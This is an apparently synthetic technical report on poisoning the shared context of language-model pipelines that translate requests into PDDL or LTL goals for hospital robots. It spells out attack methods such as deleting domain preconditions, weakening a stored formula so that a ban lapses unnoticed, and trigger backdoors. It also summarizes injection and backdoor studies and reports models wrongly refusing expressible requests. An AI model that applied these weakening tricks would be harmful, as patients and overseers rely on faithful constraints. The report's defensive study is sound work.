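# Poisoned few-shot examples, retrieved groundings and domain files in specification translation pipelines

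## How a request becomes a formal goal, and what the translator reads

A specification translation pipeline lets people direct a planning system in ordinary words. A language model, the translator, rewrites each request as a specification, a formal goal or constraint in a language with exact rules. A planner, which is a conventional search program rather than a language model, then searches for a sequence of actions that meets the specification, and a robot or another machine carries them out. *Solver-Like Behavior in Large Language Models as Formalizers* (Amonkar, Mohan and colleagues, 2026) calls this arrangement "LLM-as-formalizer", in which the planner's search has guarantees that the model's own reasoning lacks.

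Those guarantees cover only the search, so a planner given the wrong goal will find a valid plan for it. The goal depends on the request, the model, and stored text that the model reads for many different requests: worked examples of good translations, a table of places, and a file that defines the available actions. Poisoning is the deliberate corruption of this shared text. One altered entry can distort the goals produced from many later, innocent requests.

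### What a planner works from

Zuo, Piedrahita Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Planetarium*, a benchmark for translating text into planning problems, give the standard definition of classical planning. A state is the set of facts that are true at a given moment. An action has preconditions, which must hold before anyone can take it, a list of facts it adds and a list of facts it deletes. Taking action a in state s produces the new state

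γ(s, a) = (s − del(a)) ∪ add(a).

The goal is a set of facts, and any state that contains all of them is a goal state. A plan is a sequence of actions that leads from the initial state to a goal state. Classical planning assumes that nothing changes except through the planned actions, that every action has a predictable outcome, and that the planner knows the full state.

Most planners of this kind read PDDL, the Planning Domain Definition Language, which splits a task across two files. The domain file defines the types of object, the predicates (the kinds of fact that can be true) and the actions. The problem file gives the objects, initial state and goal of one particular task. Many problem files can share one domain file.

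Suppose a nurse tells a hospital robot, "Take the blood samples to the lab and stay out of the isolation ward." The robot and the samples start in the pharmacy, and two routes lead from there to the lab. The long one goes through the corridor and the hall, and the short one goes through the isolation ward. A domain file for this robot could look like this.

```
(define (domain hospital)
  (:requirements :strips :typing)
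  (:types room item)
  (:predicates
    (robot-at ?r - room)            ; the robot is in room ?r
    (item-at ?i - item ?r - room)   ; item ?i is waiting in room ?r
    (connected ?a ?b - room)        ; a door leads from ?a to ?b
    (permitted ?r - room)           ; the robot may enter room ?r
    (carrying ?i - item)            ; the robot has item ?i on board
    (delivered ?i - item ?r - room)) ; the robot has left ?i in ?r
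  (:action load
    :parameters (?i - item ?r - room)
    :precondition (and (robot-at ?r) (item-at ?i ?r))
    :effect (and (carrying ?i) (not (item-at ?i ?r))))
  (:action move
    :parameters (?a ?b - room)
    :precondition (and (robot-at ?a) (connected ?a ?b) (permitted ?b))
    :effect (and (robot-at ?b) (not (robot-at ?a))))
  (:action drop
    :parameters (?i - item ?r - room)
    :precondition (and (carrying ?i) (robot-at ?r))
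    :effect (and (delivered ?i ?r) (not (carrying ?i)))))
```

A question mark introduces a variable, and a semicolon starts a comment that runs to the end of the line, as Linköping University's *TDDC17 Artificial Intelligence* explains in its summary of the notation. The problem file for the nurse's request is shorter. (A real one would list each door in both directions.)

```
(define (problem samples-to-lab)
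  (:domain hospital)
  (:objects pharmacy corridor hall lab isolation - room
            samples - item)
  (:init (robot-at pharmacy) (item-at samples pharmacy)
         (connected pharmacy corridor) (connected corridor hall)
         (connected hall lab)
         (connected pharmacy isolation) (connected isolation lab)
         (permitted pharmacy) (permitted corridor)
         (permitted hall) (permitted lab))
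  (:goal (delivered samples lab)))
```

No line in either file forbids the isolation ward by name. The ban works through an omission. Under the rules of PDDL, which the guide *Writing Planning Domains and Problems in PDDL* sets out, every fact absent from the initial state is false. The list contains no `(permitted isolation)`, so the precondition of `move` fails for that room and the short route is closed. The planner is left with this:

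```
1. load samples pharmacy
2. move pharmacy corridor
3. move corridor hall
4. move hall lab
5. drop samples lab
```

No shorter plan works, because only `drop` makes `delivered` true, `drop` requires the robot to be carrying the samples, only `load` achieves that, and the permitted route takes three moves. If `move` did not require `permitted`, a four-action plan through the ward would reach the same goal.

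The goal covers only half of the request because a classical goal constrains only the facts it lists, and only in the final state. Adding "the robot is not in isolation" to the goal would stop the robot from finishing in the ward, but it could still drive through on the way. So `(delivered samples lab)` is the right translation only together with the precondition in the domain file and the missing fact in the initial state.

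### Reading a formula in temporal logic

Linear temporal logic (LTL) can express the ban directly, because its formulas describe a whole course of events. Tumova, Verhagen and Vahs (2026), in *Temporal logics and formal synthesis for robot planning and control*, build it up from atomic propositions, which are plain statements such as "the robot is in the lab" that are true or false at each moment. As the robot moves, it produces a sequence of sets of true propositions, which logicians call a word. For the five-action plan the word is {pharmacy}, {corridor}, {hall}, {lab}, {lab} and so on, the last set repeating without end because LTL works with infinite sequences. Four operators then cover most of what a robot needs:

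- F means eventually. F lab holds if the robot is in the lab now or at some later position.
- G means always. G ¬isolation holds if the robot is outside the isolation ward at every position (¬ is "not").
- X means next. X corridor holds if the robot is in the corridor one position from now.
- U means until. ¬lab U hall holds if the robot does reach the hall, and is outside the lab at every position before that.

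All four example formulas are true of the word above, read from its start. X and U are the basic operators. F φ is shorthand for "true U φ", and G φ for "¬F ¬φ". Some authors write F as ◇ and G as □.

The nurse's request becomes F lab ∧ G ¬isolation, where ∧ means "and". Its two halves have standard forms, which the pattern library in *Efficient Natural Language to Temporal Logic Translation for Real-Time Physical AI* (2026) lists under "visit" and "avoid" respectively. The library draws on earlier catalogues of recurring requirements.

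This formula also has a gap. It covers only the robot's location, so a robot that enters the lab with an empty tray satisfies it. The LTL version therefore fits a pipeline that controls the route and leaves loading and unloading to another routine, while the PDDL goal captures the delivery and relies on the domain file for the ban.

### From a full prompt to a PDDL goal

The simplest pipeline puts everything into one prompt. *Which LLM is Best for Translating Natural Language Goals to PDDL* (Balyo, Chrpa and Youngblood, 2026) describes one designed for video-game testers, who write instructions like "Eliminate bot b1" and don't know PDDL. For each request, the pipeline inserts the full text of the domain file, a list of the available objects with their types, and the tester's words into a template that also contains fixed instructions and one sample answer. The instructions require the model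 to reply with only a `:goal` clause or, if the domain cannot express the request, to explain why in two or three sentences. The initial state can come straight from the game, so only the goal is missing from the problem file. In the hospital example, the prompt would contain the domain file above, the five rooms, the samples and the nurse's sentence, and the correct reply would be `(:goal (delivered samples lab))`.

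The domain file is the first source of shared context. It goes into the prompt for every request about that hospital, and the planner reads it again when it searches. Balyo and colleagues expect a single domain model to serve hundreds of tests. The planner skips the file's comments, but the template passes them to the translator along with the rest of the file. A comment in ROS's *PDDL Domain and Problem File Example*, from the documentation of a widely used robotics toolkit, explains the predicate `arm-empty` as "robot isn't holding anything". A comment like this can influence which predicate the translator chooses without affecting the planner.

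The second entry point is the sample answer. Few-shot prompting places solved cases in the prompt for the model to imitate. It needs no retraining, because the model picks up the format, and to some extent the interpretation, from those cases. Balyo and colleagues use a single case from a strategy game, in which player one has made a "pulse tank" and holds at least 1,000 units of resources. They use the same template for every domain, so this case also accompanies requests about parking cars and mixing cocktails.

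The prompt leaves out the initial state, which matters for safety. An early version included the whole problem file, but accuracy dropped when the initial state was long, so the designers kept only the object list. The prompt still includes the rule that `move` requires `permitted`, but not which rooms have that fact. The goal `(delivered samples lab)` is right if the stored facts close the ward, but the translator can't determine from the prompt whether they do.

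Balyo and colleagues reported a test of six models released in 2025, using clean inputs. It included 90 requests across eight domains, and the domains could express only 45 of them. Gemini 2.5 Flash got 96% right, GPT-4.1 got 92%, and o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 got 93% or 94%. The best and worst models differed by about three answers, so the ranking deserves less attention than the kinds of error. One of the 540 replies had invalid syntax. In nine cases a model declined a request that the domain could express, so the user would have to rephrase it. In 18 cases a model produced a goal for a request that the domain could not express, and the planner would have gone ahead with something the tester had not asked for. GPT-4.1's 92% implies seven errors, but wrong refusals and wrong acceptances account for only six, so the seventh was presumably a valid goal with the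 wrong meaning.

### From a lifted formula to places on a map

Pipelines that produce LTL tend to handle place names and temporal structure separately, because they call for different kinds of knowledge. The pipeline described here combines two published systems, neither of which includes every step. *Grounding Complex Natural Language Commands for Temporal Tasks in Unseen Environments* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2023) presents Lang2LTL, which finds the place names in a command, matches them to known landmarks and translates the rest with either a fine-tuned model or one with a fixed prompt. *LTLGUARD* (Andresel, Mateis and colleagues, 2026) presents a system that retrieves worked examples similar to each request from a library and gives them to its translator, but does not handle landmarks.

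The lifted formula, which has placeholders where the names will go, joins the two halves. In Liu and colleagues' example, a command to visit a store only after the bank becomes "Go to A, but only after visiting B". Its lifted formula is F A ∧ (¬A U B), and at the end the system replaces A and B with the identifiers of the store and the bank. The hospital request goes through the same stages.

| Step | Result for the hospital request | Shared context read at this step |
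|---|---|---|
| Find the phrases that name places | "the lab", "the isolation ward" | Fixed examples in the prompt |
| Match each phrase to a landmark | lab, isolation | Descriptions in the landmark table |
| Replace the phrases with placeholders | "Take the blood samples to atom_1 and stay out of atom_2" | None |
| Translate | F atom_1 ∧ G ¬atom_2 | Pairs retrieved from the example library |
| Put the landmarks back | F lab ∧ G ¬isolation | The matches from the second step |
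| Plan and move | pharmacy, corridor, hall, lab | Tests in the landmark table for whether the robot is at a place |

The pipeline uses the landmark table twice. Each entry has an identifier, a description and a test that returns true or false for a given position of the robot. The matching step compares the nurse's phrase with the descriptions, and the planner uses the tests. An entry can have a sound description and a faulty test, or the reverse.

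A library entry for this request might pair "Go to atom_1 but never enter atom_2" with F atom_1 ∧ G ¬atom_2. Andresel and colleagues strip the names out of their stored pairs (137 in the full set) so that retrieval picks examples with the right temporal structure whatever the subject. According to Liu and colleagues, removing names also gives the model fewer symbols to choose from and lets training data from one setting carry over to another. Independent work by Amonkar and colleagues gives some support for keeping particulars away from the translator. They found that reasoning models meant only to formalize a problem started to solve it in 85% of 2,000 reasoning traces. Replacing the problem's values with placeholders removed 97% of that behaviour with no loss of accuracy, though the tests used scheduling, logic and block-stacking puzzles, not robot commands. The same generality is a drawback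 for a defender, because a pair without names can serve as an example for any request of the form "go here, avoid there" in any hospital that uses the library.

*Optimal Scene Graph Planning with Large Language Model Guidance* (Dai, Asgharivaskasi and colleagues, 2023) divides the work differently, with no separate step for matching by similarity. The model reads an outline of the building's floors, rooms and objects, replaces the names in the request with unique identifiers, and in a second call writes the formula with the help of translation examples. A checker then tests the syntax and sends failures back for correction. It also accepts only formulas that a finite path can prove true. This rules out G ¬isolation, because no finite path can prove that the robot will never enter the isolation ward. A translator would have to write something like ¬isolation U lab, which keeps the robot out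 of the ward on the way to the lab but does not restrict the way back.

One clear advantage of separate stages over a single prompt is that people can inspect what passes between them. *Scaling Trusted Autonomy* (2026) describes a robot system that separates translation, phrase-to-object matching and planning to allow this inspection, because an error in either of the first two stages can change the task the planner receives.

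### Well formed, solvable and faithful

A specification can pass or fail at three levels, and most automatic checks stop at the second.

A formal goal is well formed if a parser accepts it. `(delivered samples laboratory)` fails because the hospital's problem file has no object named `laboratory`. Andresel and colleagues use the grammar of LTL to block invalid symbols while the model is writing, rather than only checking the goal afterwards.

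A goal is solvable if some plan achieves it. *Testing the Planning Claims of LLM-Based Agents against Formal Semantics* (2026) defines the term the same way for planning tasks. `(delivered samples isolation)` is well formed but has no plan, because the robot may not enter the ward. An LTL goal can be unsolvable because it contradicts itself or because the environment rules it out. F isolation ∧ G ¬isolation contradicts itself, so a satisfiability checker, which tests whether any sequence of events could make a formula true, will reject it without any information about the building. F lab ∧ G ¬isolation ∧ G ¬corridor is logically consistent, and only a planner with the floor plan can find that no route to the lab remains. When Liu and colleagues ran Lang2LTL on a four-legged robot, 12 of the 52 commands that the system grounded correctly were impossible to satisfy, and the planner aborted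 all 12.

A formal goal is faithful if it means what the requester meant. `(delivered samples hall)` is well formed and can be solved in four actions, but it leaves the blood in the wrong room. F lab on its own is also well formed and solvable, but it lets the robot go through the isolation ward. An error can be as small as two transposed symbols. Tumova and colleagues give a sample formula that is meant, among other things, to keep a robot off an epoxy floor, but that part reads ¬G epoxy. By the definitions in their own tutorial, this means only that the robot does not stay on the epoxy forever, so a single moment off it is enough. The avoidance form is G ¬epoxy. If specialists can miss this error in a text written to teach the notation, a busy operator who glances at F lab ∧ ¬G isolation will probably miss it too.

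Zuo and colleagues asked GPT-4o, without worked examples, to write entire problem files from descriptions of simple tasks such as stacking blocks. A parser accepted 96.1% of the results and 94.4% were solvable, but only 24.8% described the right task. Many of the errors came from models that ignored the domain file in the prompt and wrote for another version of the domain, probably one from their training data. These figures are not comparable with the 92% to 96% reported by Balyo and colleagues, whose newer models had to write only the goal. Still, the gap between solvable and correct files is a reason to distrust any pipeline that treats a successful planner run as proof of a good translation. *From Solver Feedback to Faithful Plans* (2026) lists translation errors that still let the planner return a plan: a weakened goal, a missing constraint, a changed object type or a distorted action.

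Faithfulness is also harder to test, because different texts can describe the same task. For example, adding `(connected hall lab)` to the hospital goal doesn't change the task, because that fact is always true. Zuo and colleagues handle this by filling in everything that must hold in the goal state, then comparing the generated task with a reference answer as graphs. *An Extensive Evaluation of PDDL Capabilities in off-the-shelf LLMs* (2025) also counts a generated problem as equivalent only if it matches a gold standard. But a hospital has no reference answer for a request that someone has just made. Andresel and colleagues acknowledge that, without an authoritative ground truth, nobody can fully evaluate in practice whether their own system's formulas preserve the intended meaning.

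Even with a perfect reference, the equivalence test in *Planetarium* would miss a tampered domain file, because it assumes that both problem files use the same domain file and compares only the problem files. If someone deleted `permitted` from the precondition of `move`, the generated goal would still match the reference goal, but the robot would take the samples through the isolation ward.

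## Deciding which inputs an attacker could write to

Anyone who can save the domain file could be responsible for the missing precondition, and so could anyone who controls a source from which a program copies the file. So before checking the content of shared files, an assessor needs a list of all of them, with the people and programs that can change each one.

### Drawing up the inventory

It is best to start with a real request. The assessor logs the complete prompt that the translator received and every file and database that the planner opened, then traces each passage, file and database to its source. This finds inputs that design documents leave out, such as comments in a domain file. For each store, the assessor then checks who actually has write permission, including service accounts and scheduled imports, and traces each import to whoever supplies the data.

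The table below is an example for a hospital that runs a PDDL pipeline for deliveries and an LTL pipeline for routes. The last column follows from the published designs, but the staff roles, reviews and lifetimes are illustrative.

| Shared input | Who can write to it | Who reviews a change | Requests that read it | How long an entry lives | Read by |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt template, with its sample answer | Supplier's developers | A second developer | Every delivery request | Until the next release | Translator |
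| Example library | Supplier's developers; ward coordinators, through a correction form | Nobody, for corrections | Route requests that resemble the entry | No expiry date | Translator |
| Landmark descriptions | Facilities clerks | Facilities manager | Every route request that names a place | Until someone renames the room | Translator (matching step) |
| Landmark location tests | Robot installer | Installer, by a test drive | Route requests whose formula uses that place | Until the next survey | Planner |
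| Domain file: types, predicates, actions | Planning engineer; supplier's update service | A second engineer, but not for updates | Every delivery request | Years | Both |
| Domain file: comments | The same | Nobody | Every delivery request | Years | Translator |
| Site facts, such as `connected` and `permitted` | Nightly import from the building database | Nobody | Every delivery request | One night, unless the source is wrong | Planner |

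The domain file takes up two rows because the translator reads its comments but the planner skips them. If someone rewrites the comment explaining `delivered`, engineers who test the change by running old tasks will get the same plans as before.

The last row is easy to miss because these facts are in neither the domain file nor the prompt. Adding the line `(permitted isolation)` opens the ward without changing the goal, so the assessor has to check the facts or the plan. If the error is in the building database, the nightly import will restore it each time someone corrects the copy.

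*SoK* (Gong, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a review of 96 papers on robots that use large pretrained models, files each risk under the part of the system where it enters, even if the harm appears elsewhere. This is a good rule for an inventory too, because it identifies the person who can fix the entry. The review also grades an attacker's access by how much of a component the attacker can see, which is separate from whether the attacker can write to it. For example, a facilities clerk who has never seen a prompt may still be able to rename a room.

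Removing an input would be the simplest protection, but it can make translations less accurate. When Andresel and colleagues tested four small open models with parts of their system switched on and off, the versions that combined retrieved examples with grammar checks tended to improve semantic correctness the most. The gains were largest for models with little prior knowledge of temporal logic. That lack of knowledge may also make those models the most vulnerable to bad examples, though the experiment did not test this.

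### Shared stores in published threat models

*From Prompt to Physical Actuation* (Nagaraja, Bahsi and da Cunha, 2026) contains the closest published model of such a system. It analyses a ground robot whose local server sends prompts to a language model in the cloud. The server has three stores: session memory, a library of skills and tools with limits on their use, and a set of prompt assets that includes system prompts, few-shot examples and safety rules.

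All three stores lie inside a trust boundary, and the analysis assumes that everything within it is under common administrative control. It then looks for threats at six places where data crosses a boundary, such as the user interface, the camera feed and the link to the robot. None of the six covers edits to a store by a clerk or an update service, and attacks that need privileged access are out of scope. The analysis does acknowledge that corrupted content in session memory or prompt assets could take effect again each time the system builds a prompt from it, with no further action by the attacker.

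Maps and tools come in through outside services. Nagaraja and colleagues describe a compromised service that returns false map data, and a knowledge-base entry with a supposed new site policy that suspends obstacle avoidance in one zone. In their design, no component between the user and the robot independently checks whether a plan is safe. They base these findings on a diagram and leave trials on a physical robot to future work.

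Surveys of skill libraries focus more on the stored item itself. A skill is a saved routine or set of instructions that an agent loads when needed. *Safety in Embodied AI* (2026) separates poisoned skills from manipulation during prompting, because one bad skill can spread unsafe behaviour to many robots before anyone detects it. Another review titled *SoK* (2026), this one on agent skills, also covers attacks on the rule that decides when a skill applies. If an attacker can make that rule always return "yes", the agent will use the skill in situations it was never meant for. An over-broad landmark description could similarly make a pipeline select the wrong place.

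### What an attacker can change, know and want

Reviewing new entries covers the whole risk if an attacker can only add them, but the defender needs a saved copy for comparison if the attacker can alter or delete trusted entries. Deletion needs a separate check because it leaves no suspicious text behind. For example, someone could remove the examples of inexpressible requests that Balyo and colleagues put into their prompt to reduce the number of invalid goals. Fendley, Staley and colleagues (2025), in *A Systematic Review of Poisoning Attacks Against Large Language Models*, found that researchers had hardly studied poisoning by deletion, although their review covers only attacks on training.

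An attacker who controls an upstream source is harder to defend against, because the bad entry arrives through the normal process with valid credentials. A signature on the final file shows only that the usual program produced it. In *SkillJack* (2026), for example, the attacker cannot write to the skill library but plants a record in the material the agent extracts its skills from.

An attacker who edits `move` in the domain file doesn't need to know what people will request, because every delivery uses that action. But an attacker who adds a library entry has to guess, because retrieval selects entries that resemble the request. The guess is fairly easy in a hospital, since many requests follow the same few patterns and the stored pairs contain no names.

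The attacker's aim affects how soon anyone notices. Suppose the correct formula is F lab ∧ G ¬isolation. An attacker who wants the system to fail might cause the translator to write F lab ∧ G ¬pharmacy, which is impossible to satisfy because the robot starts in the pharmacy, so the planner reports an error at once. An attacker who wants a particular wrong goal might aim for F hall ∧ G ¬isolation, which leaves the samples in the hall until someone looks for them. A weakened constraint is the hardest to spot. With F lab alone, the robot can take the samples through the isolation ward. They still reach the lab, perhaps sooner than usual, and only a person in the ward would see the robot pass through.

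Some corruptions affect every request that uses the corrupted input, while others take effect only when a trigger is present. Fendley and colleagues distinguish triggers that are fixed strings from triggers that are concepts, and also describe attacks that leave the user's input unchanged. A corrupted domain file is an attack of this last kind. A corrupted retrieved example has, in effect, a built-in trigger, since it does nothing until a similar request arrives. The defender can look for it by testing a varied set of ordinary requests, but this would probably miss a trigger that is a secret code word.

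### Similar attacks, and honest mistakes

Text injected into a single request is the best-known attack on such systems. In *PINA*, Liu, He and colleagues (2026) optimized hostile text on a simulated copy of a navigation agent, then used it on real targets whose internals they could not see. An indoor agent failed its mission in 75% of attempts, with either GPT-3.5 or GPT-4 as the model, and an outdoor agent failed in every attempt. Reminding the indoor agent of its original goal lowered its failure rate only to 68.8%.

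A poisoned library entry differs from poisoned shared context partly in how long it lasts. An injected request does its damage once, and the attacker has to reach the input again to repeat it, while a bad library entry stays until someone removes it. It also needs a different defence, because a filter on incoming requests won't flag a nurse's innocent sentence. Reminding the translator to follow the user's goal is unlikely to help much either, because the poisoned example contains no rival instruction to ignore and instead leads the translator to write down the user's goal incorrectly.

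A backdoor in learned parameters lasts just as long but is harder to inspect. In *MuTRAP*, Al Nahian, Altaweel and colleagues (2025) attacked robot planners that adapt a general model with a soft prompt, a short series of learned numerical vectors placed before the request. The attacker, who either supplied the training data or had access to the training, added trigger words to a tenth of the examples and left the main model unchanged. Across seven models, the largest with 8 billion parameters, the triggers produced the harmful plan in 97.3% to 100% of tests, and accuracy on clean requests stayed at 99.4% or higher. On a real robot arm, the request "serve apple herical" led to a plan that ended with cutting a toy hand.

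No reviewer can read 64 learned vectors the way an engineer reads a library entry. The owner of a suspect soft prompt has to check where its training data came from and probably retrain it, whereas the owner of a bad example can delete it. Al Nahian and colleagues make the same comparison from the attacker's side, noting that changing or filtering the context easily defeats poisoned examples. That is true once someone knows which entry to remove. Their attack also needs someone to put the trigger word in the request, while a poisoned example can work on requests from people who don't know it exists.

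The boundary nearly disappears when the system prompt is corrupted. Guo and Cai (2025), in *System Prompt Poisoning*, define the attack as altering the prompt so that the model answers some set of user inputs differently than it would with the original. Two of their methods work through few-shot examples stored in the prompt, one using wrong answers and the other using right answers with wrong reasoning. In an example of the second method, the text correctly concludes that 9.8 is greater than 9.7, but by comparing the digits after the point as whole numbers, which would make 7.18 greater than 7.8. A reviewer who checked only the final answers would approve this example, so any explanations stored beside the formulas in an example library need review too.

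For the hospital, then, whether the sample answer is fixed or retrieved matters much more than whether it is labelled "system prompt" or "examples", because a fixed sample accompanies every request and a retrieved one accompanies only some. Guo and Cai also list ways an attacker could reach the prompt that apply equally to other shared files, including flaws in third-party libraries, interception on the network and ready-made packages that contain the bad text from the start.

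An honest mistake can produce the same file as an attack. The transposed symbols in ¬G epoxy would have the same effect in an example library whoever typed them, and the same content check would find them. A file can also become unsafe without being edited. According to the review of agent skills, a skill can be safe when written and become unsafe as its surroundings change. The same would happen to the site facts if the hospital turned the hall into a second isolation ward and nobody updated them.

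Intent matters more after the discovery. Unlike a careless maintainer, an attacker may choose errors that pass the known tests, so it helps to keep some test requests private. If an attack is possible, the hospital should also suspend the account that made the change and check everything else it wrote. This depends on records, but Nagaraja and colleagues found no tamper-evident log anywhere in their model system, which would make it hard to tell after an accident whether an operator, the model or altered data caused it.

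### The assumption of a faithful translation

Research on combining language models with formal tools often sets this problem aside. *Analyzing the Narration Gap in LLM-Solver Loops* (Huang and Deng, 2026) does so explicitly. In the systems it studies, a model turns a question q into a formula φ, a solver returns a verdict with a certificate that another program can check, and a model reports the result in words. The paper's first assumption is that φ is faithful to q, and its threat model holds the translation "fixed and faithful" to isolate the last step.

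The last step, where the model reports a conclusion from the solver's verdict, turned out to be weak. Hostile notes reversed the reported conclusion in 61% of trials with five open models, although the solver's verdict was correct each time. A prompt that warned the model about untrusted text lowered the rate to 14%. Computing the answer directly from the verdict, without the model, reduces it to zero, but the proof again requires a faithful φ.

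A planning pipeline has less need of the last step, because the robot acts on the plan without waiting for a summary. It still needs the first step, which can be written as φ = F(q, C), where F is now the translation step and C is the shared context. Poisoning replaces C with C′, and the assumption fails for every request whose meaning F(q, C′) no longer captures. Huang and Deng point out that a certificate does not cover the translation and suggest that human reviewers spend their time there rather than on verdicts that a program has already checked.

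### What nobody has tested

Searches of preprints from 2025 onwards found no experiment that poisons a complete pipeline from ordinary language to PDDL or LTL and measures the resulting goals. *Toward Secure and Reliable PDDL Formalization of Large Language Models* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses error messages from a planner to repair faulty problem files, but its experiments involve no attacker. Training and repair together raised the share of well-formed files that the planner could solve from 9.7% to 80.7% for one 8-billion-parameter model. A poisoned goal that is solvable would never trigger the repair. The method could also do harm in the hospital. One of its repairs restores a missing connection between two places so that a plan exists, and a system with the same freedom might add the missing `(permitted isolation)`.

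*Compromising Embodied Agents with Contextual Backdoor Attacks* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) is the nearest test of poisoned examples. It targeted GPT-3.5-turbo, which wrote short programs for robots after reading eight worked examples, half of them poisoned. In a simulated household, the attack succeeded in 82.5% of cases when the request contained an ordinary word such as "put" and the robot saw a blue phone. Without the trigger word, the model wrote a compromised program in 7.5% of cases. The robot's success rate on normal tasks fell only from 0.18 to 0.16, but it was already failing about four times out of five, so the small drop is a poor guide to how visible the damage would be in a working hospital.

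That attack also relied on harmful code that the attacker had already installed inside a function with an innocent name, which the poisoned examples taught the model to call. An LTL formula in a bad library entry cannot hide code this way, which should make the attack harder. But the attacker does not need hidden code, because moving one symbol in the formula can remove a ban.

The evidence for concern comes from tests of separate parts of the pipeline, including attacks on retrieval, and from tests of similar systems that produce programs or lists of actions. These tests show that stored examples can redirect a robot. They don't measure how often an attack would succeed against a current model that writes formal goals, and a newer translator might correct a wrong example or copy it more exactly. An operator who needs a success rate will have to measure it by putting known bad entries into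 an isolated copy of the pipeline.

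## Checking the worked examples shown to the translator

Each worked example pairs a request with a formula that someone considered the right translation. These pairs matter because ordinary words often allow several formulas. For example, a hospital might have the rule "Whenever lift A and lift B are not working, the robot eventually returns to base." One reading, G(¬(a ∧ b) → F base), sends the robot back if either lift fails. Here a and b mean that lifts A and B are working, and → means "if ... then". The other reading, G((¬a ∧ ¬b) → F base), sends it back only if both fail. An example with the same wording makes the translator more likely to choose the reading that example uses.

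An example also shows the model what form its answer should take. Newcomb and Ochoa (2026), in *Automatic Translation of Unstructured Requirements into Linear Temporal Logic*, gave six models two examples each, partly to show them how to type the operators, but four of the six still used other symbols at times. The model can also copy the example's formula and change only the names. This is easiest with a lifted pair, because the placeholders in the example line up with those in the request.

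Strong models benefit from examples too. *Translating Natural Language to Strategic Temporal Specifications via LLMs* (Aruta, Improta and colleagues, 2026) tested translation into ATL, a relative of LTL that describes what groups of agents can bring about. Seven examples raised GPT-5.4's accuracy from 0.69 to 0.86 and GPT-4.1's from 0.61 to 0.84. A 7-billion-parameter model fine-tuned for the task hardly changed (0.839 without examples, 0.844 with them). Fine-tuning may therefore make a translator less sensitive to a bad example, though nobody has tested this, and fine-tuning moves the problem into the training data.

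### Fixed sets and retrieved examples

Aruta and colleagues put the same seven examples in every few-shot prompt. A reviewer can read a fixed set like this in a few minutes, and if one of the examples is bad, every test request will include it in the prompt.

In a pipeline that retrieves its examples, a bad pair is absent from most prompts, so an operator can run many tests without encountering it. When it does appear, it probably has more influence than a fixed example would, because it resembles the current request.

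The best evidence on retrieved examples comes from LTLGuard, which Andresel and colleagues built around small open models. They drew the initial pairs in their 137-pair store from a catalogue of common temporal patterns, added others from verification research, and included paraphrases so that retrieval would not depend on exact wording. They translated 70 requests with parts of the system switched on or off, and the table gives the percentage of formulas with the right meaning.

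| Model | Plain prompt | Grammar rules, no examples | Grammar rules and retrieved examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-14B | 68.5 | 50.0 | 75.7 |
| Mistral-Nemo-12B | 31.4 | 27.1 | 67.1 |
| Mistral-7B | 7.1 | 5.7 | 38.5 |
| Phi-3-mini (4B) | 24.2 | 15.7 | 60.0 |

For Mistral-Nemo-12B, retrieval raised accuracy from 27.1% (19 correct formulas) to 67.1% (47), while the number of well-formed formulas rose only from 60 to 65. So the examples mostly taught the model what requests mean, and a corrupted example would distort that understanding. Qwen2.5-14B gained much less, going from 48 correct formulas with a plain prompt to 53 with retrieval.

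In a second experiment, Andresel and colleagues tested how much accuracy depends on a close match in the library. They ran Qwen2.5-14B on 36 hard requests from an earlier benchmark, 15 of which had the same structure as pairs in the library. When they removed the 15 matching pairs, accuracy fell from 75.0% to 50.0%. Under a more lenient standard, which also accepted other plausible readings of an ambiguous request, it fell from 77.8% to 63.9%. The model got nine fewer requests right under the strict standard and five fewer under the lenient one, so in about four cases the missing pair had only determined which of several reasonable readings the model chose.

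### Changing a stored formula

Andresel and colleagues also report the closest thing in this field to a test of a poisoned example. The request "Whenever a and b do not hold, c holds eventually" is ambiguous in the same way as the rule about the lifts. The system gave the "either one fails" reading, which was the benchmark's expected answer, when the library contained a near-identical pair, and the "both fail" reading when it did not.

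They then changed the formula stored with the retrieved example. In one version, they put F c under an X, so c had to come strictly later. In another, they used U to require c before a and b both held again. The output formula changed to match each time.

The paper presents this as a feature because it lets an organization teach the system its own conventions. It tests only one sentence on a compact model and reports no success rate. Every stored formula was also a defensible reading of the sentence, so the result doesn't show whether a translator would copy a formula that plainly contradicts the request. An attacker may not need such a formula, because many useful corruptions are also defensible readings.

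Here is one for the hospital. The library contains the request "Visit atom_1 and avoid atom_2" with the formula F atom_1 ∧ G ¬atom_2. Someone changes the formula to

¬atom_2 U atom_1.

If the translator copies the new pattern, the nurse's request to take the samples to the lab and stay out of the isolation ward becomes ¬isolation U lab. The ban then ends when the robot reaches the lab. Take this trace, in which the robot delivers the samples and then goes back through the ward:

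{pharmacy}, {corridor}, {hall}, {lab}, {isolation}, {pharmacy}, {pharmacy}, ...

This trace violates the original formula because G ¬isolation fails at the fifth position. It satisfies the altered formula because the robot is outside the ward at the first three positions and in the lab at the fourth.

The altered formula allows every trace that the original allows. Suppose a trace satisfies F atom_1 ∧ G ¬atom_2. Then atom_1 is true at some position j, and atom_2 is false at every position, including those before j, so the trace also satisfies ¬atom_2 U atom_1. The altered formula is strictly weaker than the original, so every route that worked before still works and the planner will not report any new failures.

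The change is also hard to catch by watching deliveries. A planner that ends its plan at the lab picks the same route under both formulas, through the corridor and the hall. The change shows only if the task continues after the lab, for example with a return to the pharmacy. The way back takes two moves through the ward and three by the safe route, so a planner that prefers short routes will go through the ward under the changed formula.

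A reviewer who sees the altered pair might well approve it, because "avoid" can mean "avoid on the way". The formula ¬isolation U lab is also legitimate in some systems. A translator for Dai and colleagues' system would have to write it, because their checker rejects permanent bans. The formula would look much more suspicious beside a request that said "never enter atom_2", so precise wording in the stored request makes a bad formula easier to spot.

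### Poisoned examples in other tasks

The best-known early experiment, reported in *Data Poisoning for In-context Learning* (He, Xu and colleagues, 2024), assumed an attacker who could edit some stored examples but did not know which model would use them or what users would ask. The attacker changed at most five words, characters or tokens in the text of each example and left its label unchanged. The tasks were classification, such as deciding whether a film review was positive.

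Swapping synonyms into every stored example cut Llama2-7B's accuracy on film reviews from 88.6% to 18.5%. It also cut GPT-4's accuracy from 95.1% to 81.5%, even though the researchers had chosen the edits using Llama2-7B. Altering only a tenth of the stored examples lowered Llama2-7B's accuracy by more than 7%. Giving the examples random labels did less harm on this task, lowering Llama2-7B's accuracy to 82.1%. The paper says that random labels reduce accuracy by less than 7%, but in its emotion recognition results they reduced the same model's accuracy from 73.1% to 43.6%.

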